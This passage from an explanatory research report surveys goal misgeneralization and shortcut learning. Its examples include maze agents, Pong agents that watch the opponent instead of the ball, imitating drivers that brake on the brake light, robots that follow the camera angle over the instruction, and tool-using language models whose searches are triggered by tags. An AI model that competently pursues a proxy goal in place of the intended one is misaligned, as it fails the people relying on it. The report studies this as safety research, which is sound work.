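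The way the objects are drawn is a more likely explanation. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, the agent often saw an object as only a few coloured pixels, so it could use little besides colour. A symbol in Brown and Young's mazes covers up to 16 by 16 pixels, and a single unit in the second layer of their network covers a patch of 20 by 20, large enough to contain a whole cross or ring.

Colour encoding may matter as much. When a yellow line becomes red, it stays bright in the red channel but goes dark in the green one. An agent that had learned from the green channel would see only the gem. In Brown and Young's mazes, relying on the green channel could have the opposite result and make an agent appear to follow shape. The floor there must be lighter than black, since black targets would otherwise be invisible. If it is white or grey, a red cross and a blue cross are both dark in the green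 channel and would look identical to such an agent. This is a conjecture, but changing the colour of the floor would be an easy test.

The choice of objects also matters. The shapes of a yellow line and a red diamond may be weak cues, and that of a red cross a strong one, in which case there is no general ranking of colour and shape. The networks also differed. Langosco and colleagues used IMPALA, a larger design, while Brown and Young used a plain network with three convolutional layers. Running both networks on both sets of objects would show how much of the difference in results is due to architecture.

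None of this explains why agents trained on a red line split evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, or why the cross attracted agents so much more strongly than the plus, which is the same shape rotated by 45 degrees.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of targets it has trained on. They call the method latent policy gradients because it simulates policy-gradient training on a few hidden ("latent") numbers instead of the real network's 4.8 million weights.

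The model describes an object by a list $\phi$ with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for each it lacks. The value of the object to the agent is

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

where $w$ is a list of ten weights that change during training, and $S$ is a fixed table of saliencies, which determines how readily each feature gains value. $S$ can also let training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. An agent facing objects $a$ and $b$ reaches $a$ with probability

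$$\frac{e^{v(a)}}{e^{v(a)} + e^{v(b)} + 1}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Simulated training adjusts $w$ to make the agent more likely to reach its target. A second term in the training objective rewards some randomness in behaviour, with a strength $\tau$, and this stops the value from growing for ever. When no distractor is present, the target's value settles at $1/\tau$. Every update pushes $w$ in the same direction, $S^T\phi$, so the end point has a simple formula:

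$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_{\text{old}}}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\; S^T\phi$$

The numerator is the gap between the value the target should have and the value it already has. The rest of the formula divides that gap among the target's features, giving more to the salient ones. Geometrically, the formula projects the weights to the nearest point where the target has the required value. A second stage of training is another projection, starting where the first ended.

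In a made-up example, every shape has saliency 2, every colour has saliency 1, there is no confusion between features, and the required value is 4. The agent first trains on a red cross. All weights start at 0, so the gap is 4. Since $\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2$ is 2² + 1² = 5, the weight for cross becomes 4/5 × 2 = 1.6 and the weight for red becomes 4/5 × 1 = 0.8. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives the value each feature adds to an object, which is 3.2 for cross and 0.8 for red, so a 2 to 1 ratio in saliency produces a 4 to 1 ratio in value.

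If this agent is offered a blue cross, worth 3.2, and a red ring, worth 0.8, then in episodes where it reaches one of them, it reaches the cross first with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.4})$, or about 92%. Both features predicted reward perfectly in training, but a moderate difference in saliency was enough to make the agent appear to follow only shape.

The same agent then trains on a red ring. The agent already values the ring at 0.8 because it is red, so the gap is 3.2 instead of 4. The shape again takes four-fifths of the gap and the colour one-fifth.

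| Training | Value of cross | Value of ring | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3.2 | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| Red ring only | 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

The agent trained in two stages values red more and rings less than an agent trained only on the red ring. It still values crosses as much as it did before the second stage, because nothing in that stage lowered their value. Given a blue cross and a blue ring, it would pick the cross about 65% of the time, even though its most recent training rewarded only rings.

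The effect is stronger when the shared feature is the more salient one. If the agent trains on a red cross and then a blue cross, it already values the blue cross at 3.2 because of its shape. Only 0.8 remains to divide, and a fifth of that goes to blue, giving it a value of 0.16, compared with 0.8 if the agent had trained on the blue cross alone. If the two targets share no features, as with a red cross and a blue ring, training on one doesn't change the values of the other's features, so the order makes no difference.

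These numbers exaggerate the advantage of shape. In the fitted model, the measure of strength that corresponds to the squared saliency is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond, so cross is about twice as strong as red, and red is stronger than diamond. This agrees with the behaviour of the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond. Red and blue should be nearly interchangeable, so the difference between their fitted strengths, 4.5 and 4.8, gives a rough idea of the noise.

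The model has 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents. Brown and Young measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed choice frequencies, where 0 is a perfect match. After fitting it only to agents with one stage of training, they used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The error was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. A version of the model that considered only the last target had an error of 0.264, which shows that earlier training matters.

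The order of training seems to matter less. On the full set of agents, a version of the model that treated both stages as simultaneous had an error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model. Reversing the stages can change a particular agent considerably, but either this accounts for little of the overall variation or the model does not yet capture it well. The full model's error is also well above 0.092, the lowest that any method with one score per object could reach on these data.

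### The likeness to blocking in animals

Psychologists found much the same pattern in animals more than half a century ago. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Leon Kamin taught rats that one cue predicted an outcome, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned little or nothing about the new cue, although it was present whenever the outcome occurred. Kamin called this blocking. The rats could learn about the added cue if the experimenter changed the outcome, for example by making it larger. This suggested that animals learn about a cue when the outcome surprises them, and that pairing the cue with the outcome is not enough.

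The Rescorla–Wagner model puts this idea into an equation, which *How common is a common error term?* gives as

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta\left(\lambda - \sum V\right)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in a cue's strength on one trial, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates for the cue and the outcome, and $\lambda$ is the maximum strength the outcome can support. $\sum V$ is the combined strength of all the cues present, so the same error, $\lambda - \sum V$, updates each of them. Once the existing cues fully predict the outcome, the error is zero and a new cue gains no strength.

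Brown and Young note the resemblance, and in the worked example it is exact. If $\lambda$ is 4, ring's learning rate is four times that of red, and red starts at 0.8, then repeated trials with a red ring divide the remaining 3.2 in the ratio 4 to 1. Ring ends at 2.56 and red at 1.44, as in the table. The first stage also matches an effect in animal learning called overshadowing, in which the more salient of two cues that appear together from the start gains more strength. Because cross had overshadowed red, red predicted only part of the reward and blocked ring only partly, whereas ring would have gained nothing if red had been worth 4 by itself.

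The animal evidence only partly fits the Rescorla–Wagner model. *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* mentions that some researchers have had difficulty replicating blocking in rats, and Dudhabhate and Costa point out that the model cannot explain why animals learn more slowly about a cue they have previously met without an outcome. The comparison between animals and agents is useful mainly because it suggests experiments. For instance, if blocking works in maze agents as it does in animals, changing the reward between stages might restore learning about the new shape.

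### Gradient starvation

Something like blocking can occur within a single stage of training if a neural network learns one feature faster than another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this. In one of its experiments, a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures modified so that brightness also indicated the correct label. The network relied on brightness and failed to learn features such as whiskers and outlines, even though they were still in the pictures.

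Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, analysed how this happens in classifiers trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the weight update from an example is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. At the start, $p$ is about 0.5. Once an easy feature has raised it to 0.98, the update is 25 times weaker for every feature in the example, including those the network hasn't yet learned to use.

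"Gradient Starvation" shows how a network can come to ignore a feature, using points on a plane that belong to two interlocking classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary. After a slight shift made a straight line possible, it used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, several standard remedies for overfitting, and a different optimizer or architecture did not restore the curved boundary. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, strengthening one feature reduces the network's final response to another. The proof covers two features, two classes and a simplified model of very wide networks, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent learning from reward.

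PPO has a similar mechanism, however. Once an agent reliably reaches its target and the critic predicts this correctly, the advantage (how much better an action turns out than expected) falls towards zero. The gradient of an action's log-probability also shrinks as the action becomes nearly certain. An agent that has learned to find red things therefore gets little further training signal to learn that they are also crosses. Some of Brown and Young's training curves fit this. Most agents' reward fell temporarily when their target changed, but it did not fall in some cases where the new target shared a feature that the agent already pursued, so those agents had few mistakes to learn from.

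Brown and Young also mention loss of plasticity, the tendency of networks to become worse at learning as training goes on, but this alone would not explain their result. They compared two groups of agents with the same amount of earlier training. In one group the two targets shared a feature, and in the other they did not. A general decline should have affected both groups, but new features gained much less value in the group with a shared feature.

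### Simplicity and frequent feedback

Starvation explains why a network keeps relying on the feature it learns first, but not why it learns that feature first. The usual explanation is that networks learn the simplest feature first. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on images of simple figures whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on images where these cues disagreed. Three quite different types of network all relied almost exclusively on colour, and ten runs with different starting weights gave much the same result.

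To measure simplicity, they looked for the smallest network that could learn to label the training images by one cue with less than 1% error. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while orientation took more than 273,000. Scimeca and colleagues argue that simple rules win because they are abundant. If someone picked a network's weights at random, the probability $p(f)$ of getting a particular rule $f$ would be at most about

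$$2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of the rule, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Each extra unit of complexity therefore lowers this limit by a constant factor, and training is more likely to end at a simple rule because so many more settings of the weights produce one.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, applies this reasoning to agents. Its example is CoinRun, where the rule "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level". A commenter objected that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many weight settings produce each rule.

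The maze agents support the commenter to some extent. Brown and Young found that an agent's first target had lasting effects on its preferences, but if abundance were all that mattered, the last target alone should determine them. Scimeca and colleagues' own experiments suggest a limit to such effects. They started networks close to a solution based on shape, and as they moved the starting point further away, retraining increasingly led back to colour.

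Simplicity is also hard to judge without specifying the network and how the image is drawn. Colour is simple for a classifier given bright figures on black, but black was the weakest feature in a maze with black walls. A cross and a plus should be about equally simple, yet their fitted strengths were 8.9 and 6.1. A ranking measured in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to another.

The other advantage that Langosco and colleagues expect a substitute to have is frequent feedback. This can't explain why an agent follows an object's colour rather than its shape, or the reverse, because the agent reaches both at the same moment. But it may explain their experiment with keys and chests. Agents earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward and finding keys was the hard part. In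 the test, with twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the display of keys it had already collected, in the top right corner of the screen.

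## Cues an agent uses as evidence and cues it travels toward

The maze agents showed which feature they followed by going to the object that had it. Other agents respond to a spurious cue without seeking it out. For instance, the language model that searched the web when it encountered an irrelevant tag did nothing to obtain more tags. This difference matters for deciding when a shortcut amounts to a proxy objective, so it helps to sort cues by their role in an agent's behaviour.

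A cue can be evidence from which the agent infers something else it needs, such as the position of a ball. It can be a selector, which determines which of several learned tasks the agent carries out. It can also be a destination the agent moves to, such as the corner of the cheese maze. This division is this report's own, not an established classification, and one cue can have more than one role. In CoinRun, for example, the critic used the end wall as a sign of coming reward, while the actor kept moving in its direction.

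Tampering with a cue should affect the agent differently depending on the cue's role. If the cue is a destination and it moves, the agent should go to the new location. If the agent infers a ball's position from another object, moving that object should make the agent miss the ball. If the cue selects the task and appears with the wrong one, the agent should carry out the task that the cue usually accompanies, possibly as skilfully as ever.

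### Playing Pong by watching the opponent

In the Atari game Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents can learn to play Pong well while largely ignoring the ball.

They discovered this with agents whose decision rules a person can read. A small neural network learns to play from a list of named quantities, such as the distance between two objects, and an algorithm then converts the network into a decision tree. In the Pong tree, the move depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation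 of 0.996.

The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle more reliable to watch. But when Delfosse and colleagues left the opponent out of the agent's input, the agent learned to play equally well, winning by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 when the opponent was included.

To check whether ordinary deep networks behaved the same way, the team made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both the readable agents and convolutional networks trained with PPO dropped to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output, had not revealed the problem. They marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that tracks the ball.

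A "lazy" opponent is a better test than an invisible one, because a network that has always seen two paddles might fail when one disappears just because the screen looks unfamiliar. The lazy opponent freezes after returning the ball and moves again once the ball is heading back toward it. Every object looks the same as usual, but the opponent's vertical position no longer tracks the ball while the agent is preparing its return.

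Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this test on agents trained with six algorithms, and all but one relied on the shortcut. In a game played to 21, the PPO agent went from winning by 18 points against the normal opponent to losing by 15 against the lazy one. Four other agents lost to the lazy opponent by 13 to 18 points. The agent trained with IMPALA won by 9 points in the normal game and by 6 against the lazy opponent, a difference well within measurement uncertainty.

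Random play scores about −20.7, so the agents that failed were still slightly better than random. A frozen opponent stays roughly where it last hit the ball, and an agent that matches its height would hit balls that come back horizontally. This might explain the few points the agents won.

By the standard of the game, the failure is incompetent, since the agent misses the ball and achieves nothing else. Delfosse and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent as having a "side-goal", as in CoinRun. On their reading, the agent could be skilfully keeping level with the opponent. The scores can't rule this out because they don't measure how closely the paddles stayed level. It is more natural to say that the agent uses the opponent's position as evidence about the ball, because this explains why the habit earned reward. But a policy that always moves toward the opponent's height would behave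 the same way under either description.

### What a collapsing score can mean

The lazy opponent is one of more than 200 alterations to Atari games in HackAtari, a collection that Blüml and colleagues made by changing values in the games' memory. Most of the alterations make a game easier or change only its appearance. In a study of 15 altered games, people with 10 to 15 minutes of practice did better on 13 of them than on the originals. The IMPALA agents, which handled the alterations best among the deep networks, lost more than half their score on 10 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

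The human results show that the altered games are not too hard, but a fall in score does not show that the agent had relied on a spurious cue, or which one. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, turning all the blocks red left the PPO agent's score about the same (391 before, 413 after). Turning the paddle and ball red reduced it to 4. The agent may have lost sight of the ball without ever having used another cue in its place.

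In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to rescue her joey from monkeys. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. But according to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns more than reaching the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Removing the monkeys therefore removes what agents had been rewarded for seeking. Scores collapse in both Kangaroo and Pong, but the reward is at fault only in Kangaroo.

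Some of the losses also come from how an agent represents position. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same network on 13 Atari games. One version received each object's position on the screen, and the other received positions relative to a central object, usually the player's character. On altered games, the first version lost 30% of its score and the second lost 4%. An agent that works with screen positions has to learn the same response again for each part of the screen, so it can fail when the scene shifts even if it attends to the right objects.

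The Pong result is more convincing than most of these because three kinds of evidence support it. The decision tree shows which cue the agent uses, the correlation explains why following that cue worked, and the lazy opponent breaks that correlation.

### The brake light and the clock

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) described cues used as evidence several years before the Pong study. It examined agents that learn by copying an expert's actions instead of by collecting reward. In its example, a network learns to drive from a camera showing the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts for a while, the light predicts very well whether the expert is braking at a given moment, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, however, it has to start braking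 while the light is still off. A network that can't see the dashboard drives better because it has to watch for pedestrians.

The brake light is an effect of braking, but the network uses it as a cue to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that makes the expert brake and so turns on the light. The failure is also called the latching problem. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes it to the imitator latching on to correlations between its current action and what came before.

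De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five standard tasks, including Pong, by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. Learners given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as learners without it, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves on unseen demonstrations more accurately than learners without it, but earned less reward when they played.

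The paper also cites an earlier driving experiment by other researchers, in a realistic video game. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but it drove a shorter distance (145 units against 269) and had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

An agent trained by reinforcement would be less likely to keep this habit of waiting for the light before braking, because it would hit things during training and lose reward. An imitator is never trained on the results of its own mistakes. De Haan and colleagues' remedy also relies on reward from acting in the environment. They trained a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and kept the one that earned the most reward. In two simple control tasks, this search took only tens of episodes.

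Reinforcement corrects an agent's reliance on a misleading cue only if that reliance lowers its reward in training. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied a case where it did not. They trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with reward for moving forward, and importance maps suggested that the agents relied on the clock and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. Importance maps had been misleading in Pong, but here there was stronger evidence, because an agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the full training target of 5,000 reward. A level unfolds in much the same way each time, so an agent can use the clock to work out where it is and what to do next.

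On 11 new levels, the clock no longer indicates what lies ahead. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are two to three times the typical variation between runs (40), but small compared with the gap between 5,000 and about 1,100. The agents had overfitted to more than the clock. The maps also highlighted clouds and background textures, which scroll backwards as the character advances.

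Song and colleagues describe the general situation by writing the observation in level $\theta$ as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the true state of the game, $f$ produces the features that mean the same in every level, $g_\theta$ produces those that change from level to level, and $h$ combines them into what the agent sees. The rules and rewards of the game stay the same throughout.

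They then analysed a simple control problem in which both parts of the observation, $f$ and $g_\theta$, contain complete information about the state. With a single training level, a policy can take a share $\alpha$ of its action from $f$ and the remaining $1-\alpha$ from $g_\theta$, and it acts perfectly for every value of $\alpha$. In a new level, $g_\theta$ encodes the state differently, so the part of the action taken from $g_\theta$ becomes noise. This is a clear case of underspecification, and it shows that an agent can rely partly on a cue.

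The agent cannot travel to the clock or the brake light, but we can still ask whether it acts to bring the cue about. A driving network that had the goal of turning the light on could tap the brake at any time. The network in the example brakes only once the light is on, which is good evidence that it does not pursue the light.

### A camera angle that overrides the instruction

When a cue acts as a selector, the resulting failure can look much more purposeful. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Like the driving network, these models learn from demonstrations. In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm learned two tasks, each of which involved picking up a bowl from a different place. Each task was always demonstrated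 from its own camera angle, so a model could tell which bowl to fetch from either the instruction or the angle.

In training, task A had always come with viewpoint A and task B with viewpoint B. In the test, the robot received the instruction for A with viewpoint B, or the reverse. Gerigk and colleagues counted an episode as a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl's position. With the largest difference in viewpoint, the model π0 took the shortcut in 99% of test episodes, and two others, π0.5 and MiniVLA, took it in all of them. All three had negligible success on the instructed task.

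π0 attempted the wrong task when instruction and viewpoint were crossed. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never took that shortcut, but it succeeded in only 10% of crossed episodes, compared with 62% when instruction and viewpoint matched. In the other 90%, it neither carried out the instruction nor reached for the other bowl.

π0 probably completes the wrong task fairly often. If it ignores the instruction, everything else it sees is just as it was in training, where it succeeded about 70% of the time. But the shortcut rate counts only attempts, so this is an inference.

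The models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data can't explain the difference between them. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language, the shortcut rate changed considerably. With Qwen2.5-VL, the replacement with the best general benchmark results, the robot still often followed the viewpoint.

They also devised a way to predict the shortcut without running the robot. A network represents each situation internally as a list of numbers, $h(x)$. For each training task, the researchers averaged these lists over the first images of the demonstrations. In a crossed situation $x$, one of the averages, $c_{\text{task}}$, shares the instruction, and the other, $c_{\text{cue}}$, shares the viewpoint. The action margin is

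$$m(x) = \frac{\lVert h(x) - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h(x) - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

If the situation is 8 units from the task average and 3 from the cue average, and the averages are 10 apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive value means the network represents the situation more like the task the viewpoint suggests. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the rankings by action margin and by shortcut rate agreed closely (Kendall's tau was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). To use the measure, someone must still know the cue in advance and set up crossed images.

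Gerigk and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction at one layer at a time. They found that in the early layers, the image pushes the network toward the wrong task. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to correct this, but in the models prone to the shortcut, the correction is weak or in the wrong direction.

### Making the viewpoint less useful

Gerigk and colleagues developed a training method called task scrubbing to make the models follow the instruction. The method adds a small classifier network and trains it to identify the current task from the image features alone. It also trains the layers that produce those features to make the classifier less accurate. Because the features keep changing, the instruction becomes a more stable guide to the task for the rest of the model.

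The table gives the percentage of crossed episodes with each outcome, without and with scrubbing, averaged over three seeds. SmolVLA-V1 is a variant of SmolVLA with an older image-and-language component, and SmolVLA-VLM is a variant without earlier training on actions. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

| Model | Follows the instruction | Follows the viewpoint | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
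| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 90 → 27 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 51 → 36 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 4 → 64 | 17 → 0 | 79 → 36 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 0 → 74 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 1 → 52 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 44 |

Scrubbing nearly always stopped the models from following the viewpoint, but they often failed at both tasks instead. MiniVLA had always attempted the wrong task, and after scrubbing it failed at both in about three-quarters of episodes. With π0.5, scrubbing worked for two seeds, but the third still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. π0.5's success rate on matched episodes also fell from 66% to 45%.

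Scrubbing also worked on other cues. On a real robot, the background had always contained a purple cup and a blue towel for one task, and a green cup and a bare table for the other. In trials that paired one task's background with the other task's instruction, SmolVLA-V1 always followed the background before scrubbing and always followed the instruction afterwards, though the team trained only one network for each condition.

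The results may be somewhat optimistic, because Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength based on performance on crossed episodes, and someone who didn't know the cue couldn't do that. The experiments also cover only two tasks.

After the models were trained, a simple classifier could still predict the task from their image features. The models still encoded the viewpoint, but it no longer determined which bowl they reached for. Finding a cue inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network acts on it.

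### Tags that call up a tool

The tool-using language models of Yang and colleagues learned by reinforcement, and their cue also selects a behavior, since a tag triggers web searches on mathematics problems. Without the tag, the model rarely searched, because it could still tell from the problem what to do. The Pong agents, however, had no working substitute for the opponent when it disappeared.

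The searches did little harm on school mathematics problems, where the model's accuracy was 83.0% with the web-index tag and 84.4% without it. The model often searched unnecessarily but still solved most of the problems, so it stayed competent and did not end up at a different objective. Accuracy fell more with another cue, an instruction to put the answer inside special markers, dropping from 93.4% to 81.6%.

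Yang and colleagues used the answer-marker cue to test how reliable a cue has to be to influence an agent. They varied the share of cued training questions that were factual and measured how much the cue raised the search rate on harder mathematics problems.

| Share of cued questions that were factual | Rise in search rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 |
| 80% | 11.7 |
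| 70% | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2.1 |

The shortcut largely disappeared between 80% and 70%. The exact point of the drop is uncertain because each percentage had only one training run, but the habit clearly persisted through far more exceptions than "go right" did in CoinRun, where exceptions in 2% of levels were enough to cause a sharp fall. One likely reason is that a CoinRun agent that misses the coin gets no reward, while a model that searches needlessly can still get full reward.

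The model also had to be good at the behaviour the cue triggered. During training, its accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but hardly changed on mathematics. When Yang and colleagues attached tags that looked like computer code to the mathematics questions, the model did not learn to run code whenever they appeared. They then moved the tags to the factual questions, which the model did learn to answer, and the tags raised the search rate by at most 3.5 points. A cue seems to strongly select a behaviour only if the model has learned that behaviour well and the cue already has some association with it.

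Yang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that a second language model judged unnecessary. The penalty reduced the effect of the search tags to 0.3 points or less, without lowering accuracy.

### When the agent ends up at the cue

A spurious cue can select an agent's destination or be the destination. In the robot experiment, the cue was the camera angle, and changing it switched the robot between two destinations it already had. The robot may reach skilfully for the wrong bowl, but it does nothing to change the camera angle. In the maze where cheese usually sat on a dish, the agent trained without enough exceptions went to the dish wherever it was, so moving the dish moved the agent's destination.

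An agent can act competently in either failure, so competence alone does not show that it is pursuing the cue, and definitions of goal misgeneralization differ in how they handle this. A more direct test would give the agent control over the cue. If the robot could turn its own camera, a policy that used the viewpoint only to choose between bowls should show no tendency to turn it toward either angle, while a policy that sought a particular view would turn the camera even when this delayed picking up a bowl.

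## Definitions of goal misgeneralization and what they say about shortcuts

Researchers largely agree that goal misgeneralization is, informally, competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Brown and Young described it in 2026 in almost the same way as the first papers had in 2022. Researchers disagree about what counts as pursuing something. Some definitions depend only on behaviour, while others require a goal inside the network, so the same shortcut can be goal misgeneralization under one definition and an ordinary error under another.

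### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent gets low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a way to make "appears to optimize" precise. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish explaining a system as a device, which follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, from explaining it as an agent, which does whatever best achieves some goal.

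A falling stone is better explained as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "heat when it is too cold", and the agent description, "keep the temperature near the setting", are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can choose good Go moves without searching ahead, but Orseau and colleagues still find it easier to explain as an agent, because "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights.

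Langosco and colleagues turn this comparison into two probabilities. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy did in one episode. Then

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \Pr(R)\,\Pr(\tau \mid R)$$

$$p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \Pr(d)\,\Pr(\tau \mid d)$$

In the first formula, $R$ ranges over possible reward functions, $\Pr(R)$ is the prior probability of each, and $\Pr(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce this trajectory. The second formula has the same form, with devices $d$, meaning fixed policies, in place of reward functions. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over the trajectories it produces in the new environment. The policy's behavioural objective is then the reward function that fits best according to Bayes' rule.

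They tried this out in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The possible goals were to reach any one accessible square, all equally likely in advance. The devices could respond only to the kind of square directly ahead of them: empty, wall, start or goal. Langosco and colleagues scripted four kinds of path instead of training a network:

- In the familiar case, the path takes the shortest route from a random start to a goal that never moves.
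- In the misgeneralizing case, the goal has moved, but the path still takes the shortest route to its old square.
- In the capability failure, the path wanders at random for 50 steps, unless it happens to meet a memorized route, which it then follows.
- In the robust case, the path takes the shortest route to the goal wherever it is.

The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

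| Path | $-\ln p_{\rm agt}$ | $-\ln p_{\rm dev}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the misgeneralizing path, an observer who starts with even odds between agent and device arrives at

$$\frac{e^{-14.1}}{e^{-14.1}+e^{-30}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-15.9}} \approx 0.9999999$$

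To reach the opposite verdict, the observer would have to start with odds of about 8 million to one against an agent. (The same sum for the capability failure gives about 0.05 instead of 0.0674, because the inputs in the table are rounded.)

This is weaker support than the probabilities suggest. The scripted paths were clear examples of each category, and the devices had no access to their position in the grid. A device with that access could reach the old goal from anywhere by storing one move for each square, so a richer set of devices might narrow the gap.

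Langosco and colleagues did not compute these probabilities for CoinRun, and the result is hard to guess. In an earlier grid experiment by Orseau and colleagues, a system that changed direction whenever it met a wall was much better explained as a device (20.1, against 45.6 for an agent). "Go right, and jump when something is in the way" looks more like that system's rule than a route to a distant square. But the only goals available in that experiment were four coloured balloons. If "get as far right as possible" were also allowed as a goal, the CoinRun agent would fit it well. The best-known example of goal misgeneralization could therefore pass or fail the formal test, depending on which goals and devices the observer allows.

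### Capability and consistency

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system, including those without rewards or trajectories. Theirs has three conditions, all of which concern the new situation:

1. The model is capable of the intended task, meaning that quick tuning would get it to do the task well, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean a better prompt or a little further training.
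2. Without tuning, its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, meaning that it does not perform the intended task well.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal, because it does perform some other task well.

Langosco and colleagues' definition has no equivalent of the first condition. Shah and colleagues added it because they would count a model's inability to do the intended task as a capability failure, even if its behavior looks purposeful.

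Their main example is an agent in a three-dimensional world that earns reward by visiting coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, still avoiding obstacles skilfully but accumulating penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only the first failure meets the definition of goal misgeneralization.

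The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to "desire" it. It doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. This is consistent with the goal of asking at least one question first.

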